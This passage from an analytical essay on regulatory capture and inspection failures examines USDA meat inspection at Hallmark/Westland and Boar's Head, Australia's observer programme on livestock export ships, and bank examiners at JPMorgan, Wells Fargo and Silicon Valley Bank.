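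The workers had a commercial reason to get the cows up. Cattle that cannot stand are more likely to have mad cow disease, so federal rules kept most of them out of the food supply. If a cow collapsed after passing inspection, the plant had to call back the government veterinarian, who could pass it only if it had an acute injury such as a broken leg. Hallmark's workers sometimes didn't call. The size of the recall is a poor guide to the danger, because the recall followed from that skipped step and nobody had shown that the beef made anyone ill. *Evaluation of FSIS Management Controls Over Pre-Slaughter Activities*, a 2008 audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general, mentions evidence of one such cow going to slaughter.

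Inspectors who find a violation are supposed to write a noncompliance record, and the plant must then fix the problem. The auditors found no sign that the inspectors stationed at Hallmark wrote one for cruelty between December 2004 and February 2008. The inspectors admitted seeing at least two incidents of active abuse. They told the workers to stop but wrote nothing, because the problem had been solved on the spot. Their training had covered the rules, which required a written record and, in the worst cases, a suspension.

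A quiet word is a natural way to deal with people one sees every day, and it may even have helped those particular cows. But it left the inspectors' supervisors with nothing to notice. It could have been a favour of the kind Tirole described, or the inspectors may just have disliked paperwork. (Some inspectors also expect no support from their managers, as Dean Wyatt, a government veterinarian, told Congress in 2010.)

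FSIS also had too few staff to watch every area of the plant all the time, and its *Questions and Answers Hallmark/Westland Meat Packing Co* (2008) acknowledged that workers might know when an inspector was around. FSIS told inspectors to watch from out of sight where they could. The Humane Society's investigator didn't have this problem because the other workers thought he was one of them.

Hallmark's veterinarian told the auditors that he had asked to make surprise visits after hours, when trucks often unloaded cattle, and that his managers refused because of possible liability. The visits might not have helped, because the auditors had no evidence that the abuse happened after hours.

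### The warning from a visitor

In December 2005, a visiting veterinary specialist had watched workers use electric prods on 33 of 100 cattle, prodding 21 of those two or three times. They did this in front of a government official, which suggests they thought it was normal. The visit produced a noncompliance record and some repairs, but no manager asked why the plant's resident inspectors had never reported the prodding. The residents had stopped noticing it, or at least stopped recording it. The specialist returned in May 2007 and found nothing wrong, a few months before the Humane Society began filming.

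USDA OIG argues, only partly convincingly, that the lack of cruelty records at Hallmark should itself have been a warning. Hallmark received 66 noncompliance records of all kinds from January 2006 to January 2008. At the 49 largest plants of its type, 2.9% of records concerned cruelty, so one would expect about two cruelty records at Hallmark. Getting none could easily be chance, and ten of the other 48 plants also had none. Hallmark's total of 66 is slightly more suspicious, because the 49 plants averaged 109 records each.

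The auditors visited ten similar plants and concluded that the failure at Hallmark was not systemic, since they found no sign of unfit cattle passing inspection elsewhere. This seems generous, because they found lapses in inspection at all ten. Veterinarians at three admitted taking shortcuts to get through their work, as Hallmark's had, and at seven the inspectors' immediate supervisors did not know about common practices that broke the agency's rules. The visits may also have missed abuse, since workers are unlikely to abuse cattle in front of an auditor.

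FSIS accepted all 25 recommendations and told inspectors to spend at least 50% more time on animal-handling checks, but only for two months. In 2009 the department banned the slaughter of any cattle that could not stand. This ended the need to judge acute injuries and removed much of the incentive to force a fallen cow up. The supervision problem persisted. After two more cases of cruelty, USDA OIG again told FSIS to make sure inspectors completed their required animal-handling checks. Its *Food Safety and Inspection Followup on the 2007 and 2008 Audit Initiatives* also called for the specialists' visits to happen on time.

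### Boar's Head

One can argue that the system never had a chance to work at Hallmark, because the records are missing, but that argument doesn't apply to the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The plant made sausages and sliced meats that people eat without further cooking, which makes *Listeria monocytogenes* especially dangerous there. This bacterium can grow in a refrigerator and is often deadly to old people. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), liverwurst from Jarratt caused an outbreak between May and November 2024 that infected 61 people in 19 states, of whom 60 went to hospital and ten died.

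Inspectors had been describing the plant's condition for years. In a letter asking for an investigation, US senator Blumenthal (2024) cited 69 violations that they had logged over about a year. That number may not have alarmed FSIS. The large cow slaughterhouses in the Hallmark audit averaged about 52 records a year, although they were a different kind of plant and the figures are much older.

In *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, Beach (2026) lists nine dates between 3 February and 19 July 2024 on which inspectors found meat residue on surfaces before work began. In February they noted a rancid smell and blood on the floor of a cooler. On 10 June they found flies going in and out of vats of pickling solution. Records going back to at least 2019 repeatedly mention standing and dripping water, in which listeria thrives.

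### The path of a finding

Local managers at the Jarratt plant must have known what the inspectors were finding. An inspector who found old meat on a machine wrote a noncompliance record in FSIS's national database, and the managers received it. The plant then had to clean the machine and restore sanitary conditions, and the inspector checked that it had done so. Inspectors also met the managers regularly. FSIS's *Memorandums of Interview* record meetings on 3, 8, 15 and 22 January 2019, attended by people such as the production manager and a quality supervisor.

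The inspectors' supervisor covered several plants and reported to a district office in Raleigh, North Carolina. Each month an algorithm listed plants with high rates of violations that mattered for public health. The district used this list to help choose which plants' records to review, and if a review raised concerns, it could lead to an in-depth assessment at the plant.

Jarratt had an assessment of this kind in 2022. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, quotes its last paragraph in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?* The paragraph warned that the violations could affect the plant's ability to make safe food if it did not deal with them properly, and ended, "No follow up visit is necessary." Marler is hardly neutral, but the closing sentence is damning on its own.

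The next in-depth assessment came in July 2024. FSIS ordered it because of both the outbreak investigation and the plant's recent records. Inspectors found meat residue again on 19 July, a week after the investigation opened. On 25 July, Maryland's health department confirmed listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst, and FSIS suspended the production line the same day. It suspended the whole plant on 29 July, after genetic tests matched the liverwurst to the outbreak.

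FSIS could therefore stop production within hours on evidence from a laboratory in another state, but it had not done so after years of reports from its own inspectors.

### Why repetition did not close the plant

A federal regulation, 9 C.F.R. 500.4, lets FSIS suspend inspection, after notifying the plant, for multiple or recurring violations, but it sets no number at which FSIS has to act. Each record at Jarratt ended when the plant cleaned up, so the plant could fail any number of times without FSIS having to suspend inspection. FSIS concluded that the records showed a pattern of conditions that raised the risk of listeria, and that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise such patterns. The NRC's inspectors had similar trouble recognising the pattern in the rust and clogged filters at Davis-Besse.

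Blaming the inspectors' training understates their superiors' responsibility, since the district could read the records in a national database. There had been a similar failure before. After a listeria outbreak in the north-eastern United States in 2002, USDA OIG found that inspectors and a poultry plant's own quality staff had both recorded leaking ceilings and meat residue on equipment during the period when the plant made the recalled food.

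FSIS can reasonably be defended for not closing Jarratt earlier, because many meat plants have dirty equipment and wet ceilings, and most of them never cause an outbreak. Fortune (2025) describes similar records from three other Boar's Head plants going back about six years, including an inspector's note of "general filth" at one in Indiana. Closing every plant with a record like this would have been very expensive. But FSIS had cheaper options, such as testing more samples or sending a senior official to look, and after the 2022 assessment it decided that even one more visit was unnecessary.

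Laboratory tests may also have been falsely reassuring. FSIS tested a product sample from Jarratt every month, its highest routine frequency, and never found the problem. If one package in a hundred had been contaminated, twelve random samples a year would have had an 89% chance of missing it. In July 2024, FSIS staff who already suspected the plant took 81 samples. Only one was positive, from a pallet jack that travelled between the raw and cooked areas.

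FSIS has since made inspectors check every week for warning signs such as leaks, condensation and building work, and its district offices must review the results. Supervisors must return in person when an assessment finds a systemic problem. The agency also piloted listeria tests of surfaces in plants that make ready-to-eat food and plans to use them nationwide (Food Safety Magazine, *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*). In October 2026, Beach reported plans for more tests in shops (*USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

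These changes let more people see the pattern, but officials still choose whether to act on it. An automatic trigger, perhaps a compulsory outside assessment after the fifth similar violation in a year, would remove that choice. It would also give plants a reason to contest every record and inspectors a reason to return to unrecorded warnings, as at Hallmark. A trigger that led to an assessment instead of a closure would probably cause less of this, because the fifth record would have milder consequences.

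### State staff doing federal inspection

The inspectors at Jarratt worked for Virginia's agriculture department. The Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962 lets FSIS pay states to inspect federally licensed plants on its behalf, which was originally useful in remote areas. State inspectors receive federal training, apply federal rules and enter their findings in the federal database, and the plants can sell in other states and abroad. FSIS aims to cover half the cost, but its funding for this has not risen since fiscal 2020, so in recent years it has paid less than half and the states have paid the rest.

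This gave Virginia a financial reason to keep inspection cheap, and it added a layer of government between the inspector and the agency that could suspend the plant. But it is a weak explanation for what happened, because the state inspectors found the dirt and reported it, unlike the lenient state bank examiners in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Also, two of the three other Boar's Head plants with similar records were in Indiana and Arkansas, which are not among the twelve states with such agreements.

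The plant reopened in February 2026 with federal inspectors replacing state inspectors, and Food Safety Magazine reports that FSIS promised 90 days of closer monitoring. Changing the inspectors' employer may shorten the chain of command, but it does not determine what happens when an inspector writes repeated records about the same machine.

### The missing inquiry

The inspector general has published no findings on Boar's Head comparable to the Hallmark audit. Henderson (2024), in *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*, reported that the office opened an inquiry in October 2024. The following year, USDA OIG's *Audit Work Plan* listed a cancelled inspection of how FSIS oversaw Virginia's meat inspection programme "at select establishments". The plan does not name Boar's Head or give a reason for the cancellation, though Boar's Head seems the most likely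 subject. The safety sections of USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) and its May 2026 successor describe no review of the outbreak. USDA OIG's *Audit Work Plan* for fiscal 2026 includes an audit of how FSIS enforces federal standards at state-inspected plants, but does not state the audit's objective.

FSIS therefore wrote the main official account of its own conduct. In it, the agency is frank about the sampling and the missed pattern but does not explain who read the records in Raleigh or why nobody there acted. There was also a criminal investigation. Marler (2026) reports in *I asked USDA where the Boar’s Head criminal investigation stands* that he asked about its progress under freedom of information law and received 78 pages, none of which answered the question.

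### Company staff take over the sorting

While these failures were happening, FSIS was moving some of its inspectors off the slaughter line. An inspector looking at a carcass can see an abscess or a smear of dung but not salmonella, which makes far more people ill. FSIS argued that company staff could remove the obviously bad carcasses first, leaving inspectors more time to check hygiene and records elsewhere in the plant.

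FSIS began testing this in 1997, eventually at five large pig plants and a greater number of poultry plants. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves. FSIS therefore had to put inspectors back on the pilot lines to look at each carcass after the company's sorters had finished.

The sorters work for a company that loses money on every carcass they discard, which makes them even more dependent on the firm than Gujarat's auditors were. Early results from the pig plants were discouraging. Meat+Poultry reports that the inspector general found that three of the ten pig plants with the most noncompliance records were in the pilot, and that one of those three had nearly 50% more records than any other plant. The inspector general also found that FSIS had not overseen the pilot properly.

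Those figures have an innocent explanation, because inspectors with more time to look for violations should find more of them. But the auditors also found that FSIS inspectors did not always check carcasses' internal organs as required, and that FSIS took no enforcement action against some plants that broke the rules.

Contamination tests would be a better comparison, but five plants are too few for a very good one. GAO warned in 2013 that results from the pilot could not be applied with confidence to the more than 600 American plants that slaughtered pigs. The department agreed to collect and analyse more information, but its 2014 evaluation still had only the five pilot plants to compare with other large ones. FSIS concluded that the pilot plants performed as well as the others and that inspectors there did more checks away from the line. This is mild evidence that the change did no great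 harm, but it gives little reason to think the change made pork safer.

In 2019 FSIS offered the system to all plants that slaughter ordinary market pigs. Company staff sort the animals and carcasses before government inspectors see them, and a line that once had up to seven inspectors has no more than three. Some foreign buyers still require government inspectors to do more of the work.

### Line speeds

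The 2019 rule also removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants that adopted the system. The department had supported the change with figures suggesting that workers at the pilot plants were injured less often. Outside researchers criticized the figures, and the inspector general later found that FSIS had not done enough to check whether the data were reliable. In the final rule, the department told critics that it had no authority over workers' safety.

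In March 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota rejected that reason for ignoring the subject and struck down the part of the rule that removed the speed limit. The department then let a few plants run faster on a trial basis while they collected injury data. In March 2025 it extended these permissions, stopped requiring the data, and announced it would write new rules to make higher speeds permanent.

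An inspector on a chicken line can do little because the birds pass so quickly. Under a system introduced in 2014, one government inspector stands at the end of a line running at up to 140 birds a minute, or 0.43 seconds per bird. Some plants have permission to run at 175 birds a minute, or 0.34 seconds per bird. FSIS is probably right that this inspector would be more useful checking drains and sanitation records. But the inspectors at Jarratt already did that sort of work, and FSIS read their findings and let the plant keep operating for years.

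## Live export records: government observers on livestock ships

Until 2018, Australia had no government inspectors on livestock ships and relied mainly on people paid by exporters for information about conditions on board. The agriculture department required exporters to hire an accredited veterinarian for ships sailing to or through the Middle East. The vet treated the animals and sent the department a report every day, then wrote another at the end of the voyage. On ships without a vet, the exporter's senior stock handler reported instead.

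Philip Moss, a former public servant whom the agriculture minister had asked to examine the department, thought the vets had an inherent conflict of interest (*Review of the Regulatory Capability and Culture of the Department of Agriculture*, 2018). He heard that some vets who had reported problems did not expect the same exporter to hire them again. Gujarat's factory auditors were in much the same position. Government employment carried a similar risk, since the department had removed Lynn Simpson, a former shipboard vet, from her job there after the industry objected to her.

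Checks in port had also become lighter. Government vets used to inspect every animal in a consignment and go aboard the ship. Under a system introduced in 2016, they inspected a sample at the exporter's premises, and for safety reasons the department discouraged them from boarding. Often no official checked how tightly the exporter had packed the pens. The department investigated a sheep voyage only if at least 2% of the animals died, so a ship carrying 60,000 sheep could lose more than 1,100 without an investigation.

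### The *Awassi Express*

Sheep cool themselves largely by panting, which works poorly in humid air. The industry therefore measures the risk by wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. In its model, heat stress in an adult merino began at 30.6°C and became lethal at 35.5°C.

In June 2017 the *Awassi Express* left Fremantle, in Western Australia, for the Gulf. Only 115 sheep died in the first two weeks. Then the wet-bulb temperature on board reached 37°C, and about 600 more died of heat stroke within a week. The exporter's vet recorded all this in the end-of-voyage report, calling it a heat stress "smash", and the department had the report by 20 July. On 1 August the ship sailed again with 63,804 sheep, and the department imposed no extra conditions.

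Moss could not establish whether anyone at the department had reviewed the report. Officials had little reason to review it under the 2% rule, because only about 1.1% of the sheep died on the June voyage.

On the August voyage, 900 sheep died on the fifteenth day and another 1,000 over the next two days, according to SBS's *No breaches on 'shocking' live sheep ship* (2018). In all, 3.76% of the sheep died. Vets Against Live Export's *The full horror of heat stress*, a campaign group's summary of the department's investigation, reports 16 days of moderate to severe heat stress. The department's immediate response was mild, requiring the exporter, Emanuel Exports, to load its next shipment 10% less densely.

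An official later told a Senate hearing that the exporter had not breached the standards, because the sheep died in a heat stress event. This mainly suggests that the standards were inadequate. The department also said in its defence that the reports it received had not conveyed how bad conditions were. That is hard to accept after the vet's account of the June voyage, although 600 deaths are easier to overlook in a written report than on film.

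A worker on the ship supplied the film, which the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast in April 2018. Farm Weekly credits the broadcast with prompting the Moss review. The footage came from five voyages, including some on which the death rate had not been high enough to trigger an investigation. Sheep Central reports that the department cancelled the licences of Emanuel and a second company in August 2018, but later dropped its criminal investigation. The footage added little to what the department knew about the number of deaths on the earlier August voyage, but it made more people aware of them and changed how people felt about them.

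### A department with two jobs

The department both promoted and regulated agricultural exports, and some of its staff told Moss the two jobs were contradictory. Others thought good regulation kept the trade going. Government policy had favoured less regulation for several years, and in 2013 the department closed its 21-person Animal Welfare Branch during a campaign to cut red tape.

Former members of the live export branch told Moss that colleagues had sometimes rewritten reports on high-mortality voyages to remove findings that reflected badly on the regulatory system. Moss also heard that, after one heat stress incident, an investigator recommended that a government vet check the exporter's heat calculations at loading, and a more senior official refused. Moss looked into these accounts and did not reject them, though the department replied that nobody had complained through its formal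 channels. Vets in the regional offices said they risked a reprimand if they dwelt on the flaws in inspections.

The department rarely punished anyone. Between January 2010 and September 2018, its 60 investigations into possible crimes led to two successful prosecutions. Its reports on high-mortality voyages took about 11 months to complete. The database that stored the shipboard vets' reports could not combine them, which made it hard to look for patterns across voyages.

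This looks like regulatory capture, and it happened without any resident inspectors. The officials who went easy on exporters worked in offices on land, so keeping inspectors out of firms does not by itself prevent capture.

Moss made 31 recommendations, including unannounced inspections, a new animal welfare branch and an outside Inspector-General to oversee the department. Several submitters had asked for an independent regulator instead, but he preferred to keep regulation within the department. The minister committed to all 31 recommendations.

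### Observers at sea

The minister had already started sending observers before Moss began work. The first sailed for Turkey in April 2018, and in May he promised one on every sheep and cattle voyage. The department never managed this, for reasons that included too few trained staff, late visas and ships without enough lifesaving equipment. The Inspector-General of Animal Welfare and Live Animal Exports' *Independent Observer Program* (2024) gives the number of voyages with an observer each year:

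| Year | Observed voyages | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59 | Programme began in April |
| 2019 | 149 | From October, observers went only on riskier voyages |
| 2020 | 8 | Pandemic pause from March |
| 2021 | 0 | Pause continued |
| 2022 | 11 | Restart in May |
| 2023 | 12 | Exporters often declared that ships had no spare cabin |

At first the department used people with varied backgrounds, and both exporters and welfare groups complained that some knew too little about livestock. By 2024 it had three full-time observers. They check the decks daily, watch the loading, and compare what the vet and stock handlers do with what the exporter promised. They are not supposed to look after the animals. If the vet neglects an official duty, the observer can order the vet in writing to correct the failure. One person can watch only one deck at a time, and only for part of the day.

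Since the restart, observers have entered their findings in an app that links each breach to the standard it violates. The app makes reports more consistent but leaves less room for free text, which could be a loss if an observer notices something odd that breaks no rule. Observers submit their data when they return to Australia, although in 2018 the minister promised daily reports and pictures from the ships.

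A voyage meets the department's criteria for an observer if it crosses the equator from a southern port, is long and complicated, involves a new exporter or ship, or is the first after a voyage with too many deaths. In 2023, 117 of the 218 livestock voyages met these criteria, but only 12 had an observer. A lack of cabin space accounted for 58% of the missed deployments.

To show that a ship had no cabin free for an observer, the exporter supplied evidence and a statutory declaration (a formal signed statement). The department's policy was to accept these declarations, sometimes on the day before departure. Some were certainly true, because the department agreed that three of the ships were too small. But eleven other ships that had not taken an observer since the restart had taken one before the pandemic. Two ships had a cabin for an observer on one exporter's voyage but not on other exporters'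 voyages. Extra stock handlers may have needed the cabins, or there may have been another innocent reason, but some ships' masters reportedly asked why they weren't getting an observer.

Exporters also had a motive to report that a ship had no room for an observer, because they pay for the observer's trip, including a business-class flight home. In practice, this gave them some control over whether the government inspected them. A legal right to put an official on board is much weaker if the exporter can decide whether there is a bed. This problem helps justify the American rule that nuclear operators must provide inspectors with an office.

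Coverage was also uneven across exporters. The 12 voyages observed in 2023 involved only five of the 15 exporters, and one exporter accounted for six of those voyages.

### Observers' reports and vets' reports

Observers found problems that nobody on board had reported. On some ships, fodder reserves had run so low that the crew had to ration feed. On others, the crew had trouble managing the layer of manure that builds up in the pens. Some of these findings led to changes in the national standards. A government review in 2020 found that reports by vets and stock handlers often lacked the detail the department needed to make decisions.

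Death rates alone can be a misleading measure of animal welfare. Vets Against Live Export told the Inspector-General about an observer's summary of a voyage on which animals suffered heat stress for 21 consecutive days but only 0.08% died. Under the old system, a death rate that low would not have prompted an investigation.

These examples make a reasonable case that observers add information, but they do not show how often an observer and a vet disagree about the same voyage. Finding out would require comparing both reports for many voyages. The public could not easily do this, because it sees only the department's edited summaries, as *Animal Welfare Risks in Live Cattle Export from Australia to China by Sea* notes.

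Some of the vets' errors would also be hard for an observer to avoid. The Inspector-General of Live Animal Exports' *Monitoring and reporting during livestock export voyages* (2020) describes large differences between temperatures read by hand and those from automatic loggers on the same decks, possibly because people took a single reading and missed the hottest part of the day. An observer with a thermometer could make the same mistake, regardless of who employed them.

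The summaries often appear months after the voyage. Exporters complain that they sometimes learn of a problem only days before their next departure, by which time the crew who could explain it may have left the ship. Welfare groups complain that the summaries leave out too much. In 2020 the Inspector-General asked the department to set a deadline for publication, and the department agreed, but the delays were still a common complaint in 2024.

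Exporters can also argue that a damaging report describes an unusual voyage. In its *Response to IO Report 55 Maritime Executive article March 2020*, the Australian Livestock Exporters' Council said a bad cattle voyage to China was not representative. That claim is hard to check without observers on a random sample of voyages.

### Did observers reduce deaths?

In July 2016 the *Al Messilah* lost between 2.5% and 4.4% of its sheep on a voyage from Fremantle to the Middle East, depending on the official count. The lower figure left out 1,286 sheep that were unaccounted for. In October 2022 the same ship carried 50,147 sheep from Fremantle to the Gulf with an observer on board, and 0.14% died, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry.

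The observer probably had little to do with the difference. The Gulf is cooler in October than in July, and the rules had changed. For the northern summer of 2018, the department cut the number of sheep allowed on a ship by up to 28%. It also required automatic watering and independent checks of ventilation, and lowered the death rate that triggers an investigation from 2% to 1%. From 2019 the government barred sheep shipments to the Middle East during the hottest months, though it exempted one ship, the *Al Kuwait*, in June 2020.

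Emanuel's shipments in 2017 show how much the season and space might affect sheep deaths. Its next shipment after the August disaster had 10% fewer sheep for the space available, and 0.52% of them died. No government observer was on board because the programme did not exist yet.

The department has made one direct comparison of cattle voyages with and without observers, using 302 voyages between July 2018 and June 2019. It excluded several routes, including those to the Middle East, where other new rules might have affected the results. On the 100 voyages with an observer, 0.094% of the cattle died, compared with 0.099% on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and a ship carrying 3,000 cattle would lose about three at either rate.

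This is weak evidence against observers. So few cattle died that there was little room for improvement, and the department had not assigned observers at random. Exporters may also have taken more care on every voyage because an observer might join the next one. The figures came from the ships' masters and do not cover suffering that animals survived.

The pandemic pause could provide a better test of whether observers reduce sheep deaths, because the summer ban and the stocking limits stayed in place while observers were absent for two years. But the Inspector-General found that the department does not regularly assess whether observers make a difference. The summer ban and the stocking limits probably caused most of the fall in deaths. Observers helped indirectly by finding problems that led to better standards.

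### Watching the department

The Australian Government's *Inspector‑General of Animal Welfare and Live Animal Exports Act 2019* (2019) created the office of Inspector-General and made its holder independent of the officials whose work they review. In March 2020 the first Inspector-General, Ross Carter, told the department to use its sanctions more often and to keep trade promotion out of regulatory decisions. Moss had raised both problems 18 months earlier. A review that December nevertheless found significant progress on several of Moss's recommendations.

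The Inspector-General can investigate and publish reports but depends on the department to carry out the recommendations. By August 2024 the office had made 41 recommendations in six reports, according to its *Implementation of Inspector-General of Live Animal Exports recommendations*. One of the earliest was to consider spreading the cost of observers across the industry, which would have weakened exporters' motive to claim that a ship was full. The department supported the idea in 2020, but four years later the Inspector-General judged that the department had still not achieved what the recommendation intended.

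The office also relies on the department for support services, as its *Annual report 2024–25* acknowledges. This does not seem to have softened its conclusions. The 2024 review found that the observer programme did not appear to provide acceptable assurance about animals' welfare across all markets. It recommended that every exporter, however low its risk, carry an observer at least once a year. The department agreed, but it had already been working on a new deployment policy for nearly four years.

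The department can also check conditions without an observer aboard, by emailing a ship's captain and demanding photographs of particular pens within a set time. Both the department and the industry consider these spot checks useful. An exporter's staff could still tidy up before taking the pictures, but they would have to do it quickly and could not choose the pens. Welfare groups want cameras to support observers, while the industry hopes cameras can replace them. In 2023 Round Pixel won a $1 million government grant to develop automated monitoring, and it has built a camera that travels along a cable above the pens. As of August 2024, the camera still needed trials at sea. The Inspector-General favoured using such technology alongside observers for now, partly because ordinary fixed cameras cannot cover enough of a ship.

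A 2024 law will end Australia's sheep exports by sea on 1 May 2028, but cattle exports will continue. Eight of the 12 voyages with an observer in 2023 carried sheep, while cattle voyages to Vietnam and Indonesia accounted for about 84% of the observer deployments missed for lack of a cabin. Ending the sheep trade could therefore remove most of the voyages that observers join, leaving mainly those they miss, unless the department enforces a minimum for every exporter.

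## Bank inquiries: losses with examiners in the building

In 2024 Australia had three full-time observers for all its livestock voyages. A single large American bank can have dozens of examiners, yet some of these banks have lost billions of dollars or cheated their customers for years.

Federal supervisors had found underlying risks at the large banks that failed between 2007 and 2009 but did not always act on them, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision What's Changed Since the Financial Crisis* (2019). In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to help it learn from the crisis. He and Christopher McCurdy of the New York Fed interviewed staff there and wrote a draft report that August.

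Beim and McCurdy found that supervisors deferred to banks, especially profitable ones. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and some waited to hear the boss's opinion before giving their own. One staff member told them that capture set in within three weeks on the job. Decisions needed wide agreement, which took time and tended to remove awkward points. According to a later Federal Reserve summary, supervisors had also gradually shifted from examining risks to examining banks' procedures for managing them, and they judged banks against each other instead of against a fixed standard.

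Deference to bankers resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. Fear of managers is a separate problem, because an agency's staff could fear their own managers even if they never met a banker. The New York Fed responded partly by hiring specialists from outside, including Carmen Segarra, who later sued it over her dismissal.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives from London. The value of these contracts depends on whether companies pay their debts. One of the office's traders took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The derivatives portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank.

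A Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, traces the OCC's missed chances to 2010. That year, examiners told the investment office to document its decisions better. Its head, Ina Drew, objected fiercely, and the OCC did not make sure the office complied. The portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, then tripled in the first three months of 2012.

In January 2012 the bank's routine reports showed the investment office exceeding a risk limit. The bank then adopted a new model that halved the office's measured risk. The OCC's examiners did not question the breach or the model, and they did not notice when some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving. They began asking about the trades in April, after newspapers had reported them, and at first they accepted the bank's assurances.

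The bank deserves much of the blame, since it left details of the portfolio out of its reports to the OCC and answered questions vaguely. But examiners did receive reports showing the breached limit. A team of 65 may also make each examiner more confident that somebody else is reading a given report.

The New York Fed had its own team at JPMorgan and had noticed risks in the investment office years earlier. According to a 2014 review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, the New York Fed planned examinations of the office but never carried them out or discussed them with the OCC. The earlier worked example assumed that a second inspector would report what they saw. At JPMorgan, the second agency saw the risk first, but this did not help because it did not tell anyone who would act.

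### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set its branch staff high sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts that customers had not requested. Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices* (2017) reports that the bank paid $185 million in penalties in September 2016, when authorities put the number of false accounts at up to 2 million. The OCC had about 60 examiners assigned to the bank.

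OCC examiners had known about the sales practices problem at Wells Fargo for more than six years. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) describes a meeting in January 2010 at which examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, a senior executive, about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the sales incentives. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The review found no evidence that the examiners asked for an analysis of the complaints or looked for their cause. By early 2010 at the latest, the examiners were also receiving the bank's own reports showing that sales violations were the largest category of complaints to its ethics line.

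The examiners mostly checked whether the bank had procedures, without testing whether they worked. In 2011 they planned to spend 66 days reviewing staff pay, possibly including a sample of cases. They cut this to a 20-day review of the bank's internal audits, without a sample. In 2013 they did what they called a high-level review of the incentive programme and found nothing that would encourage aggressive selling. They sent the bank this conclusion in January 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about the sales practices. The examiners blamed the limits of the 2013 review partly on too few staff, although the team had about 60 people.

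In March 2010 the OCC formally told the bank to build a company-wide system for managing complaints. Although the bank had not fully corrected the problem, examiners closed that finding in October 2013 and moved it into a broader one due in January 2016. In 2015 an examiner reviewed the bank's handling of complaints by documenting its planned changes and meeting its managers, and the OCC judged the oversight satisfactory while its own finding on complaints was still open.

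Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) also faults the OCC for failing to act sooner. The examiners' best excuse, that the bank misled them, is weak because they had known about the complaints for five years by the time of the 2015 examination that Tolstedt obstructed. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing that examination by withholding information about the sales practices.

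### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits exceeded the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

For years a small regional team of Fed supervisors oversaw the bank and rated its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) as strong. In February 2021 the bank moved into the Fed's programme for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and the Fed began to form a dedicated team. Supervisors asked for 20 staff in total, and the team had 15 full-time employees by December 2022. They were not necessarily based at the bank.

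The new team found problems quickly. In November 2021 it sent the bank six findings about liquidity, including weaknesses in its stress tests and its emergency funding plan. The team also considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. But after discussing it with other Fed officials and a committee that covers all the large banks, the group decided it did not have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The Fed lowered the rating in August 2022, after another examination. The downgrade would normally have led to an informal enforcement agreement, but the agreement was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later.

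On 1 December 2022 the team warned senior officials that liquidity would be the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and selling bonds to pay them could force the bank to recognise large losses. Supervisors still rated the bank's exposure to market risk satisfactory. The Federal Reserve review, published in April 2023, concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the danger of the bank's concentrated deposits or its bond strategy.

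Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* lists the emphasis on consensus and evidence among the reasons for delay. Beim had described something similar 14 years earlier. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led this review. He and the staff who had missed the risk had an obvious interest in blaming changes made under his predecessor.

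The Fed's inspector general conducted a separate inquiry, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Davis Polk, a law firm that represents large banks, argues that this inquiry did not name excessive due process or a less assertive culture as root causes, and instead blamed factors such as supervision poorly matched to the bank's main risks. Supervisors' caution and their poor focus on those risks probably each explain part of the failure. The demand for evidence delayed the governance rating by about nine months, but bolder supervisors would not have acted on a risk they had underestimated.

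### Four remedies

Regulators have tried to limit capture by rotating staff. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team to a different bank after five years. Leaders of smaller groups within the team must change positions only every ten years, and they can then spend ten more in another position at the same bank. Regulators also lose knowledge of a bank when staff move. The inspector general's review of the JPMorgan case found that the New York Fed had lost much of what it knew about the investment office through a reorganisation of its supervisors in 2011.

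The OCC also planned to move its examiners out of the large banks' offices. Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan in late 2017 because he considered it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. Some OCC teams worked in the agency's own offices anyway and others at the banks, so the agency could have compared the two. Moving the examiners probably wouldn't have changed much at Wells Fargo, where they already had the complaint figures and needed to investigate them.

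A horizontal examination looks at one subject, such as liquidity, at several banks at once. This helps examiners recognise an unusual practice that a resident team has come to see as normal, and makes it harder for one friendly team to hide a bank's weakness. But as Beim pointed out, judging banks against each other can miss a fault they all share. Its usefulness also depends on follow-up. In 2009, a Fed team carrying out a horizontal examination at JPMorgan recommended a full examination of the investment office, but the full examination never took place.

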